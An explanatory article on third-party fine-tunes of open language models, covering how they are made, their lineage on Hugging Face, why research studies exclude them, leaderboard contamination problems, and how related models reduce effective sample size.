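# Third-party fine-tunes of language models: why studies exclude them and what that does to conclusions about the original models

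## What is a third-party fine-tune?

A third-party fine-tune is a language model that someone makes by further training the weights another organisation has released. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what a model outputs for a given input. When a developer such as Meta, Alibaba or Mistral AI publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download them, train them on new text and publish the result under a new name. People have published hundreds of thousands of these fine-tunes, mostly on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Those published by individuals or small groups are usually called community fine-tunes.

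Researchers who study open models often exclude these fine-tunes and test only what the original developer released. Whether that is sensible depends on what they want to find out, and on whether anyone can separate the developer's effects on a model from those of a later modifier.

### From pretraining to a stranger's upload

Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, and its relatives make a convenient example. Pretraining starts with weights set to random numbers. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Many repetitions of this process produced Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has about seven billion weights. It is a base model, which means it predicts text and has had no later training to follow instructions.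 Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because both patterns occur in the text it learned from.

Post-training is all training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer repeats the next-token procedure on example conversations that contain good answers. In preference training, the developer supplies pairs of answers and adjusts the weights to make the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model generate answers, scores them, and trains the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Mistral AI produced Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, an instruction-tuned model, by training its base model on public collections of instructions and conversations. The instruction-tuned model has the same number and arrangement of weights as the base model, but with different values. Both are original models, meaning they come from the organisation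 that did the pretraining.

Then come the strangers. A group of French academics took Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, trained it on medical papers from the PubMed Central archive, and published BioMistral-7B. The exact model from which a fine-tune starts is its parent model, so the parent of BioMistral-7B is the instruction-tuned model and its grandparent is the base. For any chain like this one can write

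$$W_{\text{fine-tune}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{developer}} + \Delta_{\text{third party}}$$

where $W$ stands for the weights and each $\Delta$ for the change that one party made. Anyone who holds all three sets of weights can compute both changes exactly, by subtraction. Unfortunately the behaviour of the model doesn't split up the same way. The weights act together through many layers of nonlinear operations, so a change that would do little to the base may do a lot on top of the developer's change.

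### Other ways to modify released weights

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Hugging Face researchers used it to make zephyr-7b-beta from Mistral-7B-v0.1. It takes a lot of memory because the training software has to store several extra numbers for each weight.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is much cheaper. It freezes the parent's weights and trains a small addition to some of them. Weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$, LoRA trains two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$, and the model then uses

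$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant and the rank $r$ is a small number such as 16. A typical matrix in Mistral 7B measures 4,096 by 4,096 and so holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16 the two thin matrices hold 131,072, which is less than 1% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the first training step begins from exactly the parent's behaviour. Afterwards the trainer can add $BA$ into $W$ and publish a full-sized model, or publish only the thin matrices as an "adapter", which does nothing without its parent. The Zephyr team's zephyr-7b-sft-qlora is an adapter for Mistral-7B-v0.1.

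A merge combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest merge is a weighted average, $\lambda W_1 + (1-\lambda)W_2$. The models must have the same shape, and averaging tends to work when they come from the same pretraining run, because weights in the same position then have similar functions. *Darwin Family* (2026) used an evolutionary search to combine the parent models into Darwin-27B-Opus, with no further training. A merge can therefore carry the effects of several people's training even if the person who assembled it did none.

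Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision. Developers often release weights at 16 bits each. A 4-bit copy has only sixteen possible values per weight, so the software divides the weights into small groups and rounds each group on its own scale. A seven-billion-weight model shrinks from about 14 gigabytes to about 4 and fits on a laptop. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-q4f16_1-MLC is a 4-bit copy of a small instruction-tuned model from Meta. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that this copy drew about 1% of all Hugging Face downloads of models from the preceding year. It was not trained on anything new, but the rounding changed nearly all of its weights.

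Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning a model from Alibaba's Qwen series on examples prepared with R1, DeepSeek's own reasoning model. Its style of reasoning came from R1, but a family tree that follows weights omits that influence because all the starting weights came from Alibaba.

### The population on Hugging Face

The most detailed picture of these relationships comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which collected records for 1.86 million models and drew family trees based on what uploaders declared. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, an uploader can enter the parent model's identifier, or several identifiers for a merge, in a field named base_model. Despite the field's name, the parent can be an instruction-tuned model or another fine-tune. The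 site's software then labels the link as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantised copy, unless the uploader has already set the label. Laufer and colleagues used these labels to draw an arrow from each parent to each of its children.

One of their examples is the tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It contains IBM's base model and 146 derivatives. The base has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, so the remaining 128 models in the five-generation tree all descend from those two. Other trees in the data are far larger, and some run to nearly 40 generations.

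Laufer and colleagues treat each size of a model as the root of its own tree, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B belong to different families. This fits the definition of a model family as everything descended from a single pretraining run.

Only 67.04% of the models have a model card, the page of text and metadata in which an uploader describes a model, and Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says cards are optional. Models that belong to a tree nearly always have a card, but uploaders declare a model's parent in the base_model field of the card's metadata, so a fine-tune uploaded without a card looks unrelated to any other model. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models have cards whose wording indicates that they were automatically generated.

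In the same study, Laufer and colleagues compared related models by turning each model's metadata into a list of term frequencies, giving rarer terms more weight, and measuring the cosine similarity of pairs of lists. As expected, models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. Surprisingly, two fine-tunes of the same parent also resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If each fine-tune copied its parent's entries and changed a few at random, the opposite would happen, so fine-tunes must be drifting in common directions. They found drifts toward English only, more permissive licences, and shorter documentation.

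This resemblance doesn't show that sibling models behave alike. Licences, language tags and software library names describe an upload, and two models could match on all of them and still answer the same question in opposite ways. Some of the resemblance may come from the upload tools. According to Hugging Face, many software libraries add metadata to the model card automatically, so two unconnected uploaders who use the same library will end up with some of the same entries.

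The number of model repositories on Hugging Face has grown a good deal since. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, counted 2,556,240 on 3 February 2026. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, found 2,942,466 in a later snapshot, including 1,145,805 created in 2025. By 3 September the number was above 3 million, according to Huang (2026) in the company announcement *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

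These totals are a poor guide to how many fine-tuned language models exist, partly because they include other kinds of models. The model with the most children in the 2025 data generates images, and the most downloaded one detects explicit pictures. Wang and colleagues found 741,419 declared links from one model to another. Since every model with a declared parent contributes at least one link, at most 29% of the repositories in their data can have a declared parent. The rest are either originals or models whose uploaders left the parent field blank. Most uploads are also used very little. Only 97,940 of the models in the snapshot by Erfan and colleagues had more than 100 downloads.

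*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and the derivatives that named one of them as parent. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. A random sample of fine-tunes uploaded that month would consist mostly of Qwen derivatives.

### Where the line blurs

To count as a third-party fine-tune, a model must have been trained further, and it must have started from somebody else's weights. Real models can meet one condition without clearly meeting the other.

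A company can be the original developer of one model and a third-party fine-tuner of another. DeepSeek pretrains large models of its own, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a third-party fine-tune because Alibaba pretrained the underlying model. A study of "models from major developers" will therefore include fine-tunes that a study of "models whose publisher did the pretraining" would exclude.

A developer can also tune its own older model. DeepSeek made R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had released the month before. A third party could have used the same method, but R1 is an original model because one organisation is responsible for every step. Hugging Face's labels record the method but not the relationship between the two publishers. The site's staff have encouraged developers to tag their own releases in this way. In *add base model metadata*, davanstrien proposed a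 parent tag for one of IBM's own instruction-tuned models so that it would appear in a tree. One of the two models with many derivatives in the Granite tree may well be IBM's own work. A researcher who wants only third-party models therefore has to compare the publishers' names as well.

Quantised copies are the most common borderline case, and probably the most often overlooked. Under the strict definition they aren't fine-tunes, because nobody has trained them further. Laufer and colleagues count them as derivatives, but Lambert and Brand exclude copies in the formats people use to run models on their own computers, on the grounds that these would inflate the number of fine-tunes. The copies aren't always third-party either, since Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises developers to publish quantised versions of their own models.

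Quantised and repackaged copies are widely used, whoever makes them. Longpre and colleagues attribute 16.4% of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 to lmstudio-community, a single account that publishes repackaged models. One outsider's quantised copies of Darwin-27B-Opus had about 22,000 downloads by April 2026, compared with about 14,000 for the official release. People also build new models from these copies. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, listed Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune builds, as the third-largest source of derivatives on the site. A fine-tune of Qwen may therefore name Unsloth as its parent without mentioning Alibaba. Companies that host open models online can also serve quantised copies, so a researcher may test one while believing it is the developer's release.

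When a fine-tune does something, what can we infer about the model it came from? Longpre and colleagues faced a similar problem in attributing downloads. A download of a derivative can be credited to whoever made the derivative or to the developer of the original model, and they regard both as valid. Attributing behaviour is less a matter of convention, because a particular stretch of training, or a combination of stretches, caused the output.

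## Which studies leave third-party fine-tunes out, and why?

The simplest way to attribute a model's behaviour to its original developer is to test only models that nobody else has trained. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, using 92 open models that cover most of the major releases from 2019 to 2024. They studied which pretraining decisions, besides a bigger model or more text, go with better benchmark scores. They included only base models pretrained from scratch, which excluded third-party fine-tunes and merges as well as the developers' own instruction-tuned models.

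### Why a study of pretraining needs this rule

Liu and colleagues say only that their selection criteria keep the analysis consistent. There is a better reason in how the method works. For each model $M$ they recorded a set of architectural features $\mathcal{A}_M$, such as the number of weights and layers, and a set of features of the pretraining data $\mathcal{D}_M$, such as the number of tokens and the share of code. For each benchmark $T$ they then fitted a function that predicts the model's score:

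$$\widehat{s_T}(M) = f_\theta([\mathcal{A}_M; \mathcal{D}_M])$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a large collection of decision trees. They fitted it on two thirds of the models and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this three times. They compared it with a version that received only the number of weights and the number of training tokens. The full version predicted better on every benchmark, with errors about 3% to 28% smaller. The share of code in the training data was one of the most useful features, and 15–25% seemed the best compromise between programming and language tasks.

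Suppose someone adds a fine-tune of Mistral-7B-v0.1 to the data. It has the same architecture and pretraining data as its parent. From those features alone, $f_\theta$ has to predict the same score for both, so if their real scores differ, at least one prediction is wrong. Liu and colleagues also gave $f_\theta$ features of text that each model had generated, and these could differ between the two. But they included them only as evidence about the pretraining data, so using them to distinguish the two models would attribute the effects of a third party's fine-tuning to a pretraining decision.

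The differences in score can be large. In *Brainstorming*, a discussion thread about Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, one user listed how much the best fine-tune of Mistral-7B-v0.1 outscored the base model on each of six benchmarks. Liu and colleagues took their benchmarks from the same leaderboard, so one can roughly compare these gains with the average error of their full predictor.

| Benchmark | Best fine-tune's gain over the base (points) | Predictor's average error (points) |
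| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC (science questions) | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30.6 | 2.3 |
| Winogrande (working out what a word refers to) | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 35.3 | 5.1 |

Each gain is the best of many attempts, so a typical fine-tune would differ less from its parent. Still, a few models like these would obscure the effects that Liu and colleagues were looking for, at least on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The researchers could in principle have added features that describe the post-training, but most fine-tunes are too poorly documented for that.

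Even with the rule, the correlations Liu and colleagues found may not be causal, because developers who use more code may differ in other ways too. The researchers say that causal claims need experiments. They ran some, pretraining small models of 460 million weights on different mixtures of text, and the results mostly agreed with their predictions. They also list the lack of post-trained models as a limitation. A base model's advantage might shrink or disappear once developers have tuned it, and the study's data can't show whether this happens.

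### Other studies, other rules

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, also used only base models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 themselves, 200 times in all, on short passages about animals. The passages differed in one feature of style, such as how certain the writer sounded. Brazilek and Dunn then measured whether the model had shifted towards the more pro-animal of two prewritten answers. They give two reasons for using base models. A developer's instruction tuning would have been a second influence on the model's stance, unrelated to the passages. The model also never had to follow an instruction, because they only compared the probabilities of the two answers. Both reasons are sound for this experiment. But they care about the result because people ask chatbots about diets and pets, and those chatbots are instruction-tuned.

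Mehditabar, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Smart but Costly?*, rated programming models on accuracy and energy use. They started from all 2,105,378 models on Hugging Face and kept those that had "code" in the name, generated text and had at most nine billion weights, which left 5,607. They then removed the quantised copies for consistency and fairness, which makes sense because lower precision directly affects energy use. From the remaining models, they took the 22 base models with the most downloads. They give no reason for taking only base models, and it's hard to think of one. Their ratings are meant to help practitioners choose a model, and a practitioner would presumably be happy to use a good fine-tune.

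Two other studies chose their models to cover different organisations. In *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs*, Motger, Franch and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) asked ten models to recommend apps. From each major family of open models, they chose the highest-ranked instruction-tuned chat model that their hardware could run. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know population statistics such as diabetes rates by age, using original pretrained checkpoints and instruction-tuned versions. Neither team says why it left community fine-tunes out.

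Both samples still contain third-party fine-tunes. The "DeepSeek R1 32B" that Plečko and colleagues tested is a distillation of R1 onto Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. Motger and colleagues used deepseek-r1:8b. The R1 models that DeepSeek has published at that size started from Meta's or Alibaba's weights, and both companies already had a model in the sample. Motger and colleagues also probably tested quantised copies of their open models, because they ran them on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and one of them, Gemma 3 27B, needs about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

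In *Comparison of Large Language Models for Deployment Requirements*, Yaman, Schwab and colleagues (2025) list 108 models for companies that want to run one themselves. They concentrated on original models because there are so many fine-tunes that listing them all might confuse readers. They made exceptions for some medical fine-tunes, including BioMistral. They also count Dolly among the foundational models, although Databricks made it by fine-tuning a model from the research group EleutherAI. They may have taken Databricks for the original developer because it is a well-known publisher.

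### A leaderboard that let everyone in

The Open LLM Leaderboard, by contrast, included third-party fine-tunes. From 2023, anyone could submit an open model, and Hugging Face would run it on a fixed set of public benchmarks and publish the scores.

The trouble was obvious by about the start of 2024. The *Brainstorming* thread is undated, but its participants were already discussing Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in December 2023. The thread opens with a complaint that merges and models tuned with DPO (direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training) had filled the top ranks at every size. Another participant recalled that when Hugging Face added Winogrande and GSM8K to the benchmarks, many of the top models fell in the rankings and never recovered. One would expect this if their makers had been tuning for the old tests.

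Hugging Face's staff agreed that the leaderboard had a contamination problem, but said it is hard to know what data a model has seen. They said they were building a tool to detect benchmark questions in that data, and promised to test the suspicious seven-billion-parameter models and remove them if necessary. Near the end of the thread, they wrote that they had paused this work to release some evaluation software. In the meantime, the leaderboard relied on flagging models that people had reported for contamination.

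The Open LLM Leaderboard then began hiding merges by default, apparently in the first half of 2024. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369, who makes merges, objected that this grouped honest work with flagged and deleted models. Another user answered that hundreds of merges of Mistral 7B were scoring above Mixtral 8x7B, a much larger model that he found clearly better in use. He suspected that every model contains a little contamination and that merging adds it up. This was one hobbyist's impression, and nobody in the thread tested the theory.

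The staff explained that someone who fine-tunes a Llama model knows what is in the fine-tuning data, but people were now uploading "merges of merges of merges of deleted models". Nobody could reconstruct what had gone into these, so it was easy to contaminate one by accident. The staff had also noticed that after a few rounds of merging and tuning, good scores often didn't carry over to actual use.

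In June 2024 Hugging Face switched its Open LLM Leaderboard to six harder benchmarks. Its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* preserves about 7,260 entries from the first version, last updated on 25 June. According to Hugging Face's *FAQ* for the second version, the site sorted models into five categories: pretrained, continuously pretrained, fine-tuned, chat, and merges. Users could flag a model for training on the evaluation data or for copying another model without credit, and its maker could contest the flag in public. A button labelled "Show only maintainer's choice" hid all models except those from a list of trusted providers such as EleutherAI and Mistral AI, in effect using the publisher's reputation as a substitute for knowledge of the training data.

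The categories depended on submitters telling the truth. Some months later, in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit reported models in the top 50 whose own descriptions called them merges but whose makers had submitted them as something else. (The thread discusses a fine-tune of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024.) The staff offered to flag them, but fblgit pointed out that the model he had linked to wasn't contaminated, so he wanted its label corrected instead.

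On 14 March 2025 burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it among archived projects, with over 11,000 models evaluated. One user complained in reply that the remaining leaderboards covered only the big providers' models, and that people who trained their own models had nothing to compare them against.

### Six reasons, and the conclusions they protect

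The best reason to leave out third-party fine-tunes is that the study makes a claim about the developer. If a study concludes that Mistral AI's choice of data made its models bad at arithmetic, any result from a fine-tune could instead come from a third party's later training. Excluding fine-tunes rules out that explanation. A study of pretraining should also exclude the developer's own instruction-tuned models, as Liu and colleagues did, while a study of the product a developer ships has to keep them. This reason doesn't apply to claims about open models as people use them.

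Unknown training data is a problem for studies that link data to behaviour, but it is a reason to exclude fine-tunes only to the extent that the original developers are more open about their data, and many aren't. Few of the developers in the sample of Liu and colleagues had published their full pretraining data. The researchers therefore estimated its makeup by having each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and using another language model to sort these into categories such as web text, code and books. For web text, the estimated shares correlated with the documented ones at 0.916. Applied to a fine-tune, this method would pick up a mix of the original developer's data and the fine-tuner's. Among base models, the Phi and SmolLM series produced unusually many question words, probably because their developers had put question-and-answer text into the pretraining data. Base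 models can therefore also be trained on text that resembles instruction data, though in their case the original developer chose to include it.

Contamination is a reason to exclude fine-tunes from studies that measure ability with public benchmarks, because a model trained on the questions may score well only by remembering them. The reason is much weaker for studies of things without an answer key, such as which apps a model recommends. Original models can be contaminated too. Participants in *Brainstorming* cited an estimated 94% chance that Yi-34B, an original model, was contaminated, and a finding that about 10% of MMLU was in Llama 2's pretraining data. They also disagreed about what should count as contamination. GSM8K comes with its own training problems, and some argued that practising on similar problems teaches a real skill, as long as they aren't test questions with the numbers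 changed. Some of that 35-point gain may therefore reflect real skill.

Another reason to exclude fine-tunes is that related models aren't independent. A statement like "eight of ten models show this bias" means little if all ten descend from Mistral 7B, and the same concern applies to any conclusion based on counting models. Liu and colleagues applied this reasoning even to base models, counting a model as distinct only if its combination of architecture and training data was unique. Two runs that differed only in their random starting weights would count once. But independence is a reason to limit the number of models per family, and a sample with one fine-tune from each family would satisfy it just as well.

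The number of third-party fine-tunes is a practical reason to leave them out. Excluding them also lets a study make claims of completeness. Liu and colleagues can say that they covered most of the major original models in their class, and a reader can check this. Nobody could say the same about hundreds of thousands of fine-tunes. But their number doesn't justify testing none of them, because a researcher can test a sample.

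Finally, versions can vanish or change, which makes results hard to repeat. Uploaders do delete fine-tunes, but anyone who has saved the weights can rerun the test indefinitely, which isn't possible with a proprietary model. Hugging Face kept closed models off the Open LLM Leaderboard partly because their providers can change them without warning. For repeatability, a saved community fine-tune is safer than the proprietary models that Motger and colleagues and Plečko and colleagues included.

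### How much does an official label guarantee?

All of this assumes that a model with the developer's name on it is the model that the developer released. That was wrong in a prominent case in April 2025. Chatbot Arena, the first alternative that burtenshaw had recommended, ranks models by letting visitors vote between two anonymous answers to their prompt. Meta had just released Llama 4, and an entry called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental appeared on the Arena, but it wasn't the Maverick that people could download. On 8 April the organisers explained, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer.

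*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this was part of a wider practice. It identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. Providers didn't have to publish the scores of all their variants, and the version on the public ranking wasn't necessarily the one available to users.

Choosing the best of many variants inflates a score even if no variant is better than the others. If all 27 were equally good and each measured score had an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score would be about $2\sigma$ above the true level on average. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit private variants, for example to three per provider at a time. They also found that the Arena had dropped 205 of its 243 public models without notice,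 while its official list of retired models had only 47.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. NeurIPS later accepted the paper, and a statement from the Arena's organisers confirms the central fact about Maverick.

A rule of "official models only" may offer little protection, since the official model may itself be a special fine-tune that nobody else can obtain. The best remedy is to name particular published files instead of a product. The Arena's organisers did this when they added the Hugging Face version of Maverick to the ranking, and they also tightened their policies. Hugging Face gives each version of a model's files an identifying code, which the Open LLM Leaderboard recorded for every entry.

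Meta made the special version itself, so the score was still evidence of what Meta could build, but it was a mistake to read it as a score for the public model. If a third party had made the fine-tune, it would also have been unclear whether the developer was responsible for the result. Researchers can check a model's files only when its weights are public. With a proprietary model, they have to rely on the provider to tell them which version answered.

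## Do several fine-tunes of one model count as separate observations?

If ten fine-tunes of Mistral 7B all get the same question wrong, they probably inherited the error from the base model, so a researcher who counts them as ten separate observations will be too confident in the result. The ten results still provide some evidence, because any of the fine-tunes' makers could have trained the error away and none did.

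*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide for psychologists, gives a simpler example of the same mistake, in which a researcher collects 1,000 answers from one model and analyses them as if they came from 1,000 independent people.

### Related models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each pair of models, it counted only the questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. On average, the pairs gave the same wrong answer to 42.3% of these questions, compared with the 12.7% expected if the models had picked wrong options at random. In a regression that controlled for the models' accuracy, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement,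 and sharing a base architecture added 7.6.

Architecture is only a rough proxy for ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), for instance, covers six models that share the Llama 7B architecture but were pretrained separately. The effect of shared ancestry is therefore probably larger than 7.6 points. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found two Llama models that chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. One is apparently a relative of the other with image input added.

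### A refusal study with known ancestry

Isolating the effect of a shared pretraining run requires several runs that differ only by chance. Developers rarely publish these, because pretraining is expensive. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used DataDecide, a public collection of small models that includes such repeats. They took 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own filtering and mixing. DataDecide has three pretraining runs for each recipe, with different random seeds that set the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models with about one billion weights each.

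Every model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) 20 times. An automatic classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model's profile was its rate of non-refusal on every prompt. The researchers correlated the profiles of every pair of models and corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What two models share | Average correlation of their profiles |
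| --- | --- |
| The pretraining run (and so the recipe) | 0.984 |
| The recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run changed the profile a lot, and using a new recipe as well changed it only slightly more. The profiles were distinctive enough to match a model to its sibling from the same run in all 75 cases.

Even models that share neither a run nor a recipe correlate at 0.779. They still have the same architecture, size and post-training procedure, and some prompts are easy or hard for nearly every model. Chang and colleagues could estimate this general difficulty for a subset of the prompts. When they subtracted it, the gap in correlation between models that shared a run and models that shared only a recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

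They also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, on different hardware. After post-training, the profiles from these three runs correlated at only 0.844, much closer to the figure for a new seed than to the figure for a shared run. Small numerical differences during training are apparently enough to produce what is effectively a new model. This is a good reason to define a model family by the pretraining run instead of the recipe.

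The classifier missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 0.528, while a check of its labels suggested 0.278. The researchers therefore labelled answers from four models by hand, and the gap between shared-run and same-recipe pairs remained, at 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The gap also appeared at 150 million and 300 million weights, though only for one recipe. A more important limitation is that the two models in each shared-run pair learned from the same post-training examples. Two community fine-tunes of one base model usually learn from different examples, so 0.984 is best read as close to a maximum for them.

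### How often a model fails

Many studies report only an average, such as how often a model fails to refuse. Correlations between profiles ignore differences in that average. If one model failed ten points more often than another on every prompt, their profiles would still correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore also split the variance in the models' average failure rates by source. The data recipe accounted for 49% of it (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run within a recipe for 32% (16% to 59%), and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). The intervals are wide, but the recipe clearly matters more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on.

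Differences between runs are still large enough to mislead a comparison of recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the order was the reverse of the one found with the full set of models 23.4% of the time. One model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from each other. Using three models from separate pretraining runs reduces this error to 1.99 points. Based on the variance shares above, post-training a single base model ten times would reduce it only to about 2.8 points, because all ten models would share the same pretraining run.

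### Fifty models that count as six

Statisticians have a standard way to say how many independent observations a set of related ones is worth. Suppose a researcher tests $n$ models in families of $m$ and wants their average score. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the scores and $\rho$ the correlation between two scores from the same family. Each score contributes its own variance to the average, plus a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ with each of its $m-1$ relatives, so

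$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

With $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent models, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

$\rho$ is also the share of the variance that lies between families. In the refusal study, two models from one pretraining run have both the recipe and the run in common, so $\rho$ is the sum of the first two shares, 0.49 + 0.32 = 0.81. (This is close to the 0.811 in the table of profiles only by coincidence.) Fifty models from five bases, ten from each, therefore count as 50/(1 + 9 × 0.81), or about 6, independent observations.

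| $\rho$ | What fifty models from five bases are worth | Limit with unlimited fine-tunes of the same five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | none |
| 0.3 | 13.5 | 16.7 |
| 0.81 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

The last column follows from the formula, since $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches the number of families divided by $\rho$ as the families grow. When $\rho$ is 0.81, a researcher would learn almost nothing more about the average by testing another thousand fine-tunes of the same five bases.

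Suppose the fifty scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±2.8 points around the average. At $\rho$ = 0.81, the interval should be about ±8. It should be about ±11 if we also account for estimating the spread from only five families.

For community fine-tunes, 0.81 is probably too high, because their makers choose different data and methods, which adds variance within families. However, the refusal study's main set had one architecture and one size, whereas real families differ in both, which adds variance between families and would raise $\rho$. The 0.3 in the table is illustrative, not measured. A researcher with several fine-tunes per family can estimate $\rho$ from their own scores, and it will differ between benchmarks.

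Real samples are also less balanced, as Lambert and Brand's figures for Qwen show. If 34 of the fifty models came from one base and four from each of the others, a plain average would be worth about 6 independent models at $\rho$ = 0.3, compared with 13.5 for a balanced sample. Averaging within each family first and then across the five families raises this to about 11.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends reporting the number of clusters and the correlation within them. The advice concerns groups of related test questions, but it would be just as useful for families of models.

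### One per family, family effects, or a tree

The simplest remedy is to test one model per family, which leaves five models in the example above. At $\rho$ = 0.81 this loses almost nothing, since the fifty models carried only as much information as six independent ones. At 0.3 it loses more than half of the evidence. That loss can matter because samples of public models are often small to begin with, since few large models exist (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026, *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*). The researcher also needs a rule for choosing the model, or it's too easy to pick the one that fits the hypothesis. Always using the developer's release is such a rule, and it's the best argument from independence for testing only original models. But testing only that release doesn't measure how much the rest of the family varies.

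Family-level random effects let a researcher keep all fifty. The statistical model for the score of model $i$ in family $j$ is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_j$ is a deviation that the whole family shares, and $e_{ij}$ is the model's own deviation. The software estimates the variances of $u_j$ and $e_{ij}$, and $\rho$ is the first variance divided by their sum. The uncertainty about $\mu$ then reflects the number of families as well as the number of models. With only five families, though, the estimate of the first variance will be poor.

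The statistical model also has to account for other causes of resemblance. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on regional knowledge in 91 languages. The four variants of Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, scored between 34.9% and 37.0%, while the open models overall ranged from 34.7% to 67.3%. Much of the variants' resemblance may be due to size rather than family, since Mistral 7B scored 35.7% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.7%.

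Random effects for questions don't solve this problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) accounts for related questions but treats each language model as a fixed effect. That is right for deciding whether model A beats model B, but it doesn't support a claim about models outside the comparison.

Linguists have dealt with the same difficulty for much longer, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, re-examined the claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. Treating 1,182 languages as independent, he found a correlation of 0.39, with an interval well above zero. With family-level random effects, the correlation was 0.58 between families but −0.07 within them. If having more speakers caused a language to gain sounds, we would expect a positive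 correlation within families too. Jäger concludes that the correlation comes from a third factor, probably geography and historical accident.

The same thing could easily happen with fine-tunes. Suppose most derivatives of one strong base model have permissive licences. Permissive licences would then correlate with high maths scores across thousands of models, and the correlation would appear highly significant in a naive analysis.

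Family effects have a weakness of their own, which is that they treat all relatives as equally close. In Jäger's example, Spanish would be as close to Greek as to Portuguese. He therefore also fitted a model that uses a family tree, in which the covariance between two languages falls with the length $t_{ij}$ of the path between them:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j) \propto e^{-\lambda t_{ij}}$$

By this reasoning, a fine-tuned model would resemble its parent more than its cousins. If each round of fine-tuning left a correlation of 0.8 between a model and its parent, two siblings would correlate at 0.64 and two cousins at 0.41.

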